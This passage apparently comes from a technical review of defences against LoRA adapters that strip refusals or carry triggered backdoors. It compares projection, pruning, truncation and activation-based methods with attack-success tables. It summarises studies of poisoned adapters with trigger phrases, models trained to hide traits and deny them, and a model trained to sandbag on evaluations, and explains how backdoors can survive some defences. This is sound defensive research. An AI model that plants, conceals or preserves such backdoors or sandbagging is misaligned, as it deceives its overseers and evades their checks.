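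Removing the alignment directions worked no better. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed them, harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but math accuracy fell faster, so removing random directions would have been the better defense.

A safety subspace could still lie outside the top alignment directions, so they also compared the updates with one another. They took the leading output directions of two updates, Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ columns, and computed

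overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and alignment should overlap most, because they push safety in opposite directions along the same axes. Instead the largest overlap was between the harmful and the math updates. These two start from the same aligned model and come from similar training runs, which may explain part of the result. That explanation doesn't cover the models tuned only on safe responses, where the math update overlapped most with the safety update itself.

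Their last experiment looked at hidden states. Math prompts and harmful prompts activated overlapping subspaces, and the subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the subspace for math prompts.

This result is compatible with a finding by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), because two sets of points can fill the same subspace and still be separable along one direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that a linear probe, a classifier that reads the hidden states along a single direction, could tell harmful prompts from benign ones. After refusals had been trained out of six models, the probe's AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was still 0.75 to 0.995. The probe did almost as well on base models that had never had safety training (0.907–0.944) as on their aligned versions (0.946–0.976). It seems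 to detect what a prompt is about, which a model can represent and still answer the prompt.

### Do the studies conflict?

Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared one with skill updates, so their findings mostly don't contradict each other. A safety adapter and a math adapter can both lie outside the eight strongest directions of a weight matrix and still share many of the other 4,088.

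Zhou and colleagues' claim that the safety subspace is isolated from general capabilities is harder to reconcile with the overlap results. However, their subspace comes from a model's outputs on harmful prompts, while Ponkshe and colleagues projected onto directions taken from weight differences. Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that no linear subspace isolates safety also goes somewhat beyond their data. They tested the high-energy directions of several updates and activations, which could miss a weak direction that matters a great deal to refusal. Projecting a mixed math-and-harm adapter away from Zhou and colleagues' subspace, with a random subspace of equal size as the control, could settle much of the disagreement.

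Ponkshe and colleagues' results are more relevant to a defender because they edited updates that contained both a skill and harmful behavior. The directions given by an alignment matrix matter to behavior in general, so projecting an update onto or away from them changes the skill and the harm together.

### CSULoRA's partial correction

If the directions overlap, deleting everything outside an estimated safety subspace will delete some skill. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore shrinks most of the update by varying amounts and deletes none of it. It needs the adapter and the usual pair of base and aligned models, but no training data.

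It starts from the same alignment matrix V as Safe LoRA but keeps only V's leading directions, enough to cover 95% of its energy. The leading output directions give a projector P, and the leading input directions give a projector R. Together these split an adapter's update into four blocks:

- PΔWR, the fully aligned block, which reads from and writes to the estimated safety subspaces.
- PΔW(I − R) and (I − P)ΔWR, the partly aligned blocks, which lie in the subspace on one side only.
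- (I − P)ΔW(I − R), the non-aligned block, which lies outside on both sides.

The four blocks add up to ΔW, and their energies add up to its energy. The method leaves the fully aligned block unchanged. For each other block D, it looks for a replacement X that stays close to D but isn't too large, by minimizing

½‖X − D‖_F² + ½λ‖X‖_F².

Setting the derivative to zero gives X − D + λX = 0, so X = D/(1 + λ). Each block simply shrinks by a constant factor. The penalty λ depends on how much energy the block holds:

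λ = E_D / (E_full + 0.05·E_total),

where E_D, E_full and E_total are the energies of the block, the fully aligned block and the whole update.

Suppose the fully aligned block holds 10% of the energy, the two partly aligned blocks hold 20% each and the non-aligned block holds 50%. The denominator is then 0.15. The partly aligned blocks have λ = 1.33 and keep 43% of their size, while the non-aligned block has λ = 3.33 and keeps 23%. Even if one block held all the energy, λ would be 20 and the block would keep about 5%.

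The four rescaled blocks can add up to a matrix of rank 2r, so the last step truncates the sum to rank r and splits it into new B and A matrices.

This procedure does not identify harm. If the fully aligned block holds 90% of the energy and a small backdoor makes up a non-aligned block with 2%, the backdoor keeps 98% of its size. The method also preserves an update that reverses the main component of alignment training, because that update lies inside the subspace on both sides. Safe LoRA's score has the same limitation.

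Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on rank-16 adapters trained on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. Utility in the table is the average IFEval score, and ASR is the share of AdvBench prompts that got no recognizable refusal.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct utility | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ASR | Gemma-3-4B-it utility | Gemma-3-4B-it ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
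| No adapter | 73.57 | 2.69% | 76.50 | 2.50% |
| Plain LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58% | 84.42 | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12% | 85.06 | 4.04% |
| RESTA | 66.47 | 5.19% | 63.57 | 6.54% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73% | 85.78 | 1.35% |

On Llama, CSULoRA kept 60% of the adapter's utility gain and brought the attack success rate slightly below that of the model without an adapter. On Gemma, it did not reduce utility, but its lead over Safe LoRA was small, at about 14 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. These results come from a single training run per model.

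Safe LoRA may have failed on Llama because of its settings. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the released code's default threshold of 0.5 and did not tune it for each model. Their results reverse the pattern that Hsu and colleagues reported, in which Safe LoRA worked well on Llama-2 and less well on an earlier Gemma model. A threshold that suits one model is evidently a poor guide to what will suit another.

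CSULoRA's advantage could also come from shrinking the update more evenly across layers, regardless of direction. The comparison does not include an adapter scaled down uniformly to the same size, so it can't rule this out.

### Independent tests of Safe LoRA

Lee and colleagues ran a control for Safe LoRA, comparing a Safe LoRA-style projection with simply shrinking the update by a matched amount. Shrinking reproduced the projection's repair, as one would expect, since the formula in Safe LoRA's code mostly makes the update smaller.

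Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, came to a similar view of the mechanism through a quite different test. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it to sandbag, meaning to answer worse when a prompt looked like an evaluation than when it looked like ordinary use. They applied Safe LoRA's released projection code and checked whether the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt shrank. Their standard has four parts:

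- The reduction must be statistically reliable. The gap fell by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval running from a 16-point fall to a 6-point rise, so Safe LoRA failed.
- It must hold up on questions from new subjects. The reduction there was below their threshold.
- The change in the weights must match the claimed mechanism. They computed how far the update points along the gradient that installs the gap, divided by how far it points along the gradient for the task itself. An edit that targets the attack should lower this ratio, and methods designed to do so scored about 0.3. Safe LoRA scored 0.891, well above the cutoff of 0.6 and typical of general shrinkage.
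- The method must work about as well on a second behavior, in this case sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two reductions differed by 27.3 points.

Safe LoRA therefore failed all four checks, or three if one classes it as a shrinkage method from the start, but none of the 46 entries in the audit passed all four. Konrad and colleagues describe the audit as narrow and not a judgment of Safe LoRA in general. There is little reason for an alignment matrix to contain directions that prevent sandbagging, which is different from a loss of refusals. The ratio also comes from only one attention block in the middle of the model, so if Safe LoRA's threshold left that block unedited, the ratio would be the same as the original adapter's.

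Methods that apply a safety subspace during training also have limits. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module to the model before training. With harmless training data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA reduced ASR only from 94–96% to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen. Because the module is added before training, someone who downloads a finished adapter can't use SaLoRA.

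### If the subspace is real but shared

Suppose safety depends on certain output directions that skills also use. Let u be one such direction, and write the adapter's update along it as u(s + h)ᵀ, where s responds to ordinary task inputs and h to harmful requests. An output-side edit can only multiply this update by some factor γ, which scales s and h equally and so leaves the ratio of skill to harm in the weights unchanged.

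Such an edit can still be useful, because behavior doesn't always change in proportion to the weights. Halving an update might restore refusals with little loss of task accuracy, and CSULoRA's results on Llama look roughly like this. The simplest such edit is to lower the scaling factor β, which requires neither an alignment matrix nor a base model. A defender can measure refusals and task accuracy at a few values of β as a baseline. A projection is justified only if it preserves more task accuracy than this baseline at the same refusal rate.

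Adding refusal directions back, as Zhou and colleagues do, avoids damaging the skill the adapter teaches. This requires a fine-tuning run on harmful examples, though the resulting correction should be reusable for other adapters on the same model. The method also leaves the untrusted adapter's update in place, including any response to a backdoor trigger.

Locating safety correctly may not be enough to protect it either. Lee and colleagues found the depth in each model at which restoring clean hidden states brought refusals back, then froze every layer up to that depth and trained on 100 harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this froze 18 of the 32 layers, but training the layers above them still cut refusals from over 90% to at most 1%. By the same reasoning, an adapter can weaken refusals without altering the directions that a defender has labeled as safety.

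Input-side edits can separate s from h more easily, because harmful and ordinary requests differ along at least one direction in the hidden states. To use that difference, a defender has to run prompts through the model and look at its activations, since the alignment matrix alone doesn't show which inputs trigger an adapter's harmful responses.

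## Does dropping small singular directions or rank components remove a backdoor?

A defender can also drop parts of each update, which doesn't require an alignment matrix. Truncation drops the singular directions with the smallest singular values. Defenders hope that the advertised skill lies in the directions with large singular values, because most of the training data is for that skill, and that a backdoor learned from a few poisoned examples lies in the directions with small ones. Pruning instead drops rank components, or the whole update to some layers.

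### The case for truncation

Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that truncation gives the best approximation of a matrix at any lower rank. If ΔW_k keeps the k largest singular directions of an update, then every matrix X of rank k or less satisfies

‖ΔW − X‖_F² ≥ ‖ΔW − ΔW_k‖_F² = σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ².

With singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, for example, keeping two directions loses 2 of the 22 units of energy, or 9%.

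A small error in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. Suppose the coordinates of an input x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error in the output is then exactly ‖ΔW − X‖_F², so truncation is the best choice for inputs that favor no direction. Real inputs do favor some directions. If a direction with σ = 1 responds to a trigger, and the trigger's activation has length 10 along it, the output has length 10. An ordinary input with length 2 along the largest direction produces an output of length 8. Truncation would remove this backdoor with little effect on ordinary behavior. But a skill can also depend on a small direction, and the theorem does not rule out a backdoor in the large ones.

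Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, studied how a skill is distributed over an adapter's directions. They trained rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for math, code, instruction following and commonsense questions. They then changed the singular values and left the directions alone. To decide which values to change, they ran 128 calibration examples and computed

gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ

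for each direction, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW. This is the rate at which the loss changes as σₖ grows. Editing two matrices per layer changed only 1,024 numbers in the Llama adapter, and in the best case it raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 74.0% to 78.4% with no retraining. Tian and colleagues conclude that a few directions carry most of the task effect and that many of the others are neutral or harmful.

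As a control, randomly raising and lowering singular values never moved the score by more than 0.7 percentage points in any of the eight combinations of model and task. The skills evidently did not depend on the exact singular values of most directions.

This only partly supports truncation, because Tian and colleagues ranked directions by sensitivity, not size, and deleted none of them. They argue that training gives substantial energy to directions that do not help the task, which makes size a poor guide to usefulness. Their edits could also do serious damage. The rule that produced the CommonsenseQA gain cut the IFEval score of Qwen3-8B's instruction-following adapter from 59.0% to 17.3%.

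### Where hidden behavior sits

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each trained with LoRA to have one of 14 hidden traits, such as giving Anthropic researchers only praise, and then trained not to confess it. To test truncation as an auditing tool, researchers cut every matrix in these adapters to rank 1. They gave each model 15 prompts about unusual habits and passed the answers to GPT-5, which had ten guesses at the trait.

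Truncation should have erased the trait if the small directions held it. GPT-5 named the trait 85–98% of the time for adapters that had learned it from synthetic documents, compared with 18–38% for adapters trained on chat transcripts, which is close to the baseline for other auditing methods.

The researchers suggest that the largest direction holds the trait and the smaller ones hold the effect of training the model not to confess it, though they did not verify this. The adapter matrices they examined mostly had a stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F²/σ₁², between 1 and 2, so the largest direction held at least half of the energy. If they are right, truncation would help an auditor by removing the concealment, but it would leave the trait that a sanitizer needs to remove.

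The comparison with backdoors is loose. GPT-5's success depended largely on whether a model could describe its own trait. Even before the training against confessing, the document-trained models confessed in 59% of their answers and the transcript-trained ones in 10.5%, so the low scores for transcripts don't show that truncation removed anything. The trait is also much of what an AuditBench adapter teaches, whereas a backdoor shares its adapter with a skill. Truncation least often exposed the traits most like backdoors, which appeared only in certain contexts. In a further test on a model trained to have 52 separate biases, rank 1 exposed none of them, while ranks 2 and 3 exposed three each.

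Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked at actual triggers. They poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data with the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". From each of four attention matrices in one late layer, they computed five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
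- the entropy, −Σπⱼ log πⱼ with πⱼ = σⱼ/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

The table gives the AUROC of each statistic used alone, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
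| Concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

An update's size says little about whether it is poisoned, but the way its strength is spread across singular directions is more informative. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report that poisoned updates concentrate more of their strength in the leading directions and have lower entropy. For each model, a classifier using all 20 numbers correctly labeled all 50 clean and all 50 poisoned test adapters. The test and training sets used the same two kinds of attack, so the perfect score may not extend to other backdoors. However, the OrthoPurify paper, which proposes a defense for vision-language models, reports nearly identical spectra in clean and poisoned updates.

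Truncation always keeps the top singular direction, and in another of their measurements, on Llama, the payload moved into that direction as the poisoning rate rose. They converted the top singular direction of one attention matrix into a ranked list of vocabulary words and recorded the rank of the payload, a word beginning with "HACK", scoring it as 21 if it was not in the top 20. The average score was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at a 1% poisoning rate, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

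A rough calculation suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters. If each training example pushes the update by one unit, n poisoned examples produce a total push of about n, because they share a trigger and a payload and so push in similar directions. Benign examples on varied topics push in mostly unrelated directions, so n of them produce a total of only about √n. In a set of 1,000 examples, the benign ones therefore contribute about 31, compared with 10 from ten poisoned examples or 50 from fifty. This ignores what the benign examples have in common and the fact that pushes shrink once a model has learned the payload, but the measured trend is similar. Truncation might therefore remove a lightly trained backdoor, but the attacker chooses how many poisoned examples to use.

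### Why rank components are arbitrary

Pruning rank components has a further problem, because the same adapter can be split into different components. For any invertible r × r matrix R, BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A), so replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A can change the components but not the adapter's singular directions.

Pruning methods for LoRA are based on defenses for ordinary neural networks. Fine-Pruning (2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Mixing neurons together in an ordinary network usually changes what it computes, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A LoRA adapter has no nonlinear function between A and B, so its components can be mixed without changing what the adapter computes.

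Even a diagonal R can distort a pruning score. Multiplying one column of B by 10 and dividing the matching row of A by 10 leaves the component's contribution unchanged, but makes its activation, the number that A passes to B, a tenth as large. A method that removes the least active component may now remove this one. Multiplying each activation by the norm of the matching column of B corrects for this rescaling.

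Dropping rank components does not correct for mixing. If R evenly mixes eight components, one of which carried the backdoor, each new component holds an eighth of it. Dropping one new component then removes only an eighth of the backdoor, along with an eighth of the skill. Ordinary training can produce a mixture like this without any effort by the attacker, because nothing assigns each behavior to its own component.

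### Pruning a poisoned Qwen adapter

Fu and Gao compared several of these edits on their poisoned rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had an ASR of 60.4% over 240 queries before any defense. They tested removing the least active components, as in Fine-Pruning; removing the components most sensitive to the trigger, following Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021); and removing the top directions, which they call "SVD truncation".

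Perplexity in the table measures how poorly the model predicts reference answers to benign questions, so lower is better. A dash marks a value that Fu and Gao do not report.

| What the edit removes | Number removed | ASR | Drop in the norm of B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active components | 1 | 49.2% | 6.30% | – |
| Least active components | 4 | 0.0% | 29.19% | 26.49 |
| Most trigger-sensitive components | 1 | 28.7% | 6.47% | – |
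| Most trigger-sensitive components | 2 | 0.0% | 13.48% | 26.87 |
| Random components | 2 | 5.4% | 13.40% | 28.56 |
| Top singular direction | 1 | 0.0% | 35.56% | 31.17 |
| All of B | 8 | 0.0% | 100% | 24.59 |

Neither ranking found a single component that held the backdoor. Fu and Gao attribute this to the backdoor being spread over several components, and the reported reductions in the norm of B support their explanation. If all eight columns of B were equally large, removing one, two or four would reduce its norm by 6.5%, 13.4% or 29.3%, and the reported reductions are all within 0.2 percentage points of these values. The adapter therefore had no small components to drop, as one would expect if each component were an arbitrary mixture.

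Fu and Gao found the sufficient numbers, four and two, by looking back over the attack results. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, and a number that works for one adapter may fail for another. Removing the two most trigger-sensitive components from a second poisoned adapter for the same model reduced its ASR from 25.0% to 4.6%.

### What random pruning implies

Removing two of the eight components at random reduced ASR from 60.4% to 5.4%. This edit replaces BA with BDA, where D is a diagonal matrix with six ones and two zeros. Each component survives with probability 3/4, so the average of D is ¾I and the average edited update is exactly ¾ΔW for every factorization. Random pruning therefore shrinks the whole update by 25% on average and adds noise that depends on which components are removed.

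The backdoor may be so fragile that many edits of this size would break it. Removing the two most trigger-sensitive components did better than chance by only 13 of 240 queries. If the backdoor is that fragile, an ASR of zero is weak evidence that a method has located it.

The smaller model's backdoor may still work on its exact training trigger, despite the remaining ASR of only 5.4%. That trigger is only one of the 20 suffixes in the 240 queries, so a backdoor that responded to it every time and to almost nothing else would succeed on about 12 queries, or 5%. Fu and Gao measured this pattern on an undefended adapter for Qwen2.5-3B, which had an ASR of 100% on its training trigger and 5.4% on the 240 queries. Random pruning may have only made the backdoor more selective. The same may be true of the second adapter, where the attack still succeeded on 11 queries, or 4.6%.

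Separate results for the exact trigger would settle which reading is right. Uniformly scaling the adapter to 75% would also help by showing whether the shrinkage or the noise causes the effect. In either case, random pruning is a more demanding control than removing a random output direction, which Fu and Gao also tried. Removing that direction left ASR at 72.9%, but it barely changed the adapter, because a random direction among 896 output dimensions lies almost entirely outside the eight-dimensional space the adapter writes to.

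### Removing the top direction

Deleting only the largest singular direction in each matrix brought ASR to 0%. This adapter's backdoor therefore needed the large directions, whereas truncation drops the small ones in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The deletion result does not show that the largest direction alone is enough for the backdoor to work. Fu and Gao did not test rank-1 truncation, which might also disable the backdoor because it would discard more than half of this update's energy on average (the top direction of ΔW holds 44.6%).

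Top-direction removal reduced the norm of B by 35.56%, compared with 19.02% for the paper's own trigger-difference projection, which selects a direction from the model's activations. Top-direction removal also had the worst perplexity in the comparison. Every edit in the table that kept part of the adapter left the model worse at predicting the benign answers than it was with no adapter. Perplexity can miss other skills, but by this measure a defender would have done better to discard the adapter.

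Removing one direction can also fail. On a poisoned adapter for another model, Spark-X2.6-4B, Fu and Gao multiplied all of B by a constant. With a constant of 0.7, the backdoor still worked on 91.7% of prompts with the training trigger. At 0.5 it worked on 25.0%, and it disappeared only at 0.3. They conclude that the backdoor is spread redundantly over all eight rank components. Dropping either the largest or the smallest directions of such an adapter would probably leave enough of the backdoor for it to work.

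### Pruning whole layers

Removing the entire update to a layer avoids the problem of arbitrary components. *Safe Pruning LoRA* and *S3LoRA* both set ten of these updates to zero. They count each attention matrix as a layer, so Llama-2-7B-Chat has 128. Neither paper tests its method on a triggered backdoor.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* selects layers by the distance between an update and its projection, d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖_F, where P is built from the alignment matrix. It converts each distance into a score called E-DIEM:

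E-DIEM = (d_max − d_min)/IQR × (d − mean of d).

IQR is the interquartile range of the distances, the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles. The maximum, minimum, range and mean are the same for every layer, so the layers with the highest scores are those with the largest d, and the normalization doesn't affect which ten layers the method removes.

P has the same formula as Safe LoRA's exact projector, which normally leaves an update to a square matrix unchanged, so d should be zero for Llama-2 apart from rounding error. If the code instead uses Safe LoRA's substitute for that projector, PΔW is close to zero and the method removes approximately the ten largest updates.

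Despite this, pruning worked well against weakened refusals. The tests mixed 1,000 ordinary examples with the 100 harmful ones in PureBad. They also compared removing the selected layers with projecting them, a comparison missing from Safe LoRA's own tests, though only for this choice of layers.

| Ordinary data | Model | Plain LoRA ASR | ASR with ten layers projected | ASR with ten layers removed |
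|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.32% | 6.73% | 6.92% |
| Dialogue summaries | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.52% | 6.23% | 5.73% |
| Dialogue summaries | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.52% | 9.07% | 8.85% |
| Dialogue summaries | Gemma-7B-it | 70.46% | 29.65% | 25.64% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.81% | 7.32% | 7.18% |
| Alpaca | Gemma-7B-it | 85.32% | 15.43% | 14.31% |

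Removal did at least as well as projection in five of the six cases and nearly as well in the sixth. On Llama-2 with dialogue summaries, removing ten layers reduced the Rouge score only from 31.04 to 30.86. These results fit the view that Safe LoRA's projection works mostly by deleting updates, and they give a defender little reason to prefer it to removal, which is simpler.

*S3LoRA* needs only the adapter. For each layer it computes a Spectral Sharpness Index,

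SSI = σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σₕ),

where h is the number of singular values it keeps, and removes the ten layers with the highest values. This is essentially the concentration statistic that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found useful for detecting poisoned adapters, although S3LoRA first processes the update to limit the influence of extreme entries. It then multiplies all the singular values by the update's average row and column norms to restore information about size. That factor cancels in the ratio, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the index still measures only shape.

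The index did not clearly separate a few layers from the rest. In one Llama-2-7B-Chat adapter, the cutoff was 0.44 for removing five layers and 0.39 for removing twenty. The choice of ten layers came from testing several numbers on that adapter, where removing five, ten, fifteen or twenty layers gave attack success rates of 1.35%, 1.23%, 1.41% and 1.54%.

These differences are small, and there was little harm to repair, since the adapter, trained to plan tasks, had an ASR of 2.36% before pruning, lower than the 3.65% of the model without it. A second adapter, trained on the AgentInstruct data, started at 21.15%, again slightly below the unmodified model's 22.14%. S3LoRA lowered this to 16.34% with almost no loss of task quality, compared with 17.39% for Safe LoRA and 15.74% for Safe Pruning LoRA. S3LoRA also reports results for Gemma-7B-it on dialogue summaries, but the utility figures are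 nearly the same, row by row, as those Safe Pruning LoRA reports for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so at least one of the two sets is probably mislabeled.

A triggered backdoor could survive either method by working through the layers that remain. Fu and Gao tested their projection on different parts of the Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter. Editing only the last eight of the 24 layers lowered ASR from 60.4% to 0%, while editing only the attention matrices left it at 46.2% and editing only the first eight layers raised it to 68.8%. A score based on distance or concentration does not measure which layers the trigger depends on, so pruning by that score could leave the backdoor intact or even strengthen it.

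## Can a backdoor's direction be found from the model's activations?

Activations can show which part of an adapter responds to a trigger, while norms and concentration scores can't because they come from the weights alone. If a defender runs the same prompt with and without the trigger, the change in the adapter's output is the trigger's effect. Defenders usually don't know the trigger, but Fu and Gao found that on most of their models, polite phrases such as "thank you" led to almost the same direction as the real trigger did.

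### Trigger-difference projection

Fu and Gao treat each adapted matrix separately. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 of them, seven in each of its 24 layers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take 12 harmless technical instructions, such as how to back up a MySQL database, and six suffixes. Adding each suffix to each instruction gives 72 more prompts.
2. Run all 84 prompts through the model with the adapter loaded. For each matrix, record the adapter's output BAz, where z is the matrix's input averaged over tokens.
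3. For each of the 72 pairs, compute the difference δ = BA(z_suffix − z_plain).
4. Subtract the mean of the 72 differences from each of them, stack the results and compute the SVD. The top output direction, u, is the trigger-difference direction.
5. Replace B by (I − uuᵀ)B, and leave A and the base model unchanged.

The whole procedure took 4.8 seconds on a laptop GPU.

Each δ is B multiplied by a list of r numbers, so it is a weighted sum of B's columns. For a rank-8 adapter, the 72 differences therefore span at most eight dimensions, although most of the matrices have 896 or 4,864 outputs. This makes the search much easier. It also limits the method, because projecting out all eight directions would set B to zero and leave only the base model.

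The direction differs from one matrix to the next. Fu and Gao also tried using one direction for all matrices with the same output width. Its cosine similarity with the matrices' own directions was only 0.08 to 0.14, and it lowered ASR on their main Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter from 60.4% to 24.2%, while separate directions lowered it to 0%.

That edit reduces the norm of B by 19% but removes about a third of its energy, or squared norm. Squared norms add, so if B starts with a norm of 1 and ends with 0.81, the deleted part has a norm of 0.59.

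The direction u is still a better target than a rank component. When Fu and Gao deleted only 37% of B's part along u, they changed B by 21% of its norm, and ASR fell to 19.6%. Pruning the most trigger-sensitive rank component changes B by about 35% of its norm but left ASR at 28.7%. Concentrating the same 21% change in the last eight layers lowered ASR further, to 12.5%.

### Why polite suffixes can replace the trigger

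Let a = A(z_suffix − z_plain) be the r numbers that A passes to B when a suffix changes the input. Write B's singular values as σ₁ > σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, with output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ. Then

Ba = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀa)uᵣ.

B multiplies the part of a along v₁ more than any other part, which tilts the output toward u₁. The part of Ba along u₁ has length σ₁|v₁ᵀa|, and the rest has length at most σ₂‖a⊥‖, where a⊥ is the part of a perpendicular to v₁. Dividing gives Fu and Gao's bound on the angle θ between Ba and u₁:

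tan θ ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) · ‖a⊥‖/|v₁ᵀa|.

For a single prompt this doesn't guarantee much. The median σ₂/σ₁ in the main adapter was 0.67, and the median tan θ was 1.40, an angle of about 54 degrees. (Fu and Gao report that the inequality held in all 11,880 cases they checked, but a proven inequality can't fail, so this is a check on their code.)

Pooling many prompts brings the direction much closer to u₁. Suppose B has singular values 3 and 2, and four suffixes change a by (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). The outputs are (3,2), (3,−2), (−3,2) and (−3,−2). Each is 34 degrees from the first axis, but together they vary most along it, so the SVD returns exactly that axis. In the main adapter, the median cosine similarity between u and u₁ was 0.92 with polite suffixes and 0.88 with a set that included the true trigger.

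A second bound covers the pooled direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the centered a's, κ₁ their variance along v₁, and κ⊥ their largest variance along any other vⱼ. Then

sin(angle between u and u₁) ≤ σ₁σ₂‖Σ‖ / (σ₁²κ₁ − σ₂²κ⊥),

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The bound holds only if σ₁²κ₁ > σ₂²κ⊥. That condition can fail when σ₂ is close to σ₁, or when the suffixes change a mostly along directions other than v₁. In the example, changes of (±1, ±2) would give outputs of (±3, ±4). The condition fails because 9 × 1 is less than 4 × 4, and the SVD returns the second axis.

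Even when the condition holds, the bound is loose. Since ‖Σ‖ is at least κ₁, the right-hand side is never below σ₂/σ₁, so at the median ratio of 0.67 the theorem can't guarantee a cosine above 0.74. The theorem explains why polite suffixes tend toward u₁, but the evidence that their cosine reaches 0.92 comes from measurement.

The ratio σ₂/σ₁ also depends on how the adapter is factored. Anyone can rewrite BA so that B has perpendicular columns of equal length, moving the differences in size into A. All of B's singular values are then equal and the theorem no longer applies, yet every prompt produces the same output and the procedure finds the same u. So σ₂/σ₁ doesn't reliably indicate whether the projection will work. The projection depends only on the product BA, which is an advantage over pruning rank components.

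If almost any suffix leads to B's largest output direction, u₁, the procedure removes the adapter's strongest output rather than detecting a backdoor. It works when the backdoor depends on that output. When Fu and Gao applied it to an adapter trained only on clean data, it still removed 23% of B's norm. A defender could also compute u₁ from B without running any prompts. On an adapter with three triggers, deleting u₁ reduced B's norm by 24.9%, while deleting the direction found with polite suffixes reduced it by 21.9%, so using the activations made the edit somewhat smaller, at least on that adapter.

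### Results with and without the trigger

Fu and Gao compared four levels of knowledge about the trigger using the three-trigger adapter, which is also for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives ASR on three sets of queries: 12 prompts with each true trigger, the same 12 prompts with 20 suffixes, and 50 new prompts with those 20 suffixes.

| Suffixes used to find u | True triggers (36 queries) | 20 suffixes (240 queries) | New prompts (1,000 queries) | Drop in the norm of B |
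|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.4% | 36.3% | 61.8% | – |
| All three triggers and three generic strings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| One of the three triggers | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 19.8% |
| Guessed symbols, such as "###" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.3% |
| Polite endings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.9% |

The last column of ASR figures is the most informative because the smaller tests reuse the 12 prompts that Fu and Gao used to find u. On their main adapter, the method worked equally well with new prompts, reducing ASR from 70.3% to 0%.

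The run with one trigger supports the view that u comes mainly from B. With one suffix, step 4 subtracts the trigger's average effect and leaves only how that effect varies between prompts. If u had to match the trigger's own effect, this should have hurt the method badly, but the attack succeeded on only one query in 1,000.

Fu and Gao then repeated the projection on other models, with these results:

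| Model | Weight precision | ASR on training trigger, before | ASR on 240 queries, before | ASR on 240 queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16-bit | 100% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16-bit | 50% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4-bit | 100% | 34.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 12.9% | 0% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 4-bit | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
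| Spark-X2.6-4B | 4-bit | 100% | 17.5% | 16.2% |

The zeros for the larger Qwen models are weaker evidence than the zero for the smallest one. On Qwen2.5-3B, the backdoor responded almost only to its exact training trigger, so the main test was the 12 prompts with that trigger. None of them still worked, but zero successes in 12 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. Qwen2.5-7B started with 31 successful queries, so its zero is only slightly stronger evidence.

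These triggers are all short strings at the end of a prompt, mostly code comments. A backdoor triggered by a sentence's grammar can survive the projection. An ASR of 0% also doesn't mean that the backdoor has been removed from the weights, since brief training on a few poisoned examples can restore it.

### The failure on Spark-X2.6-4B

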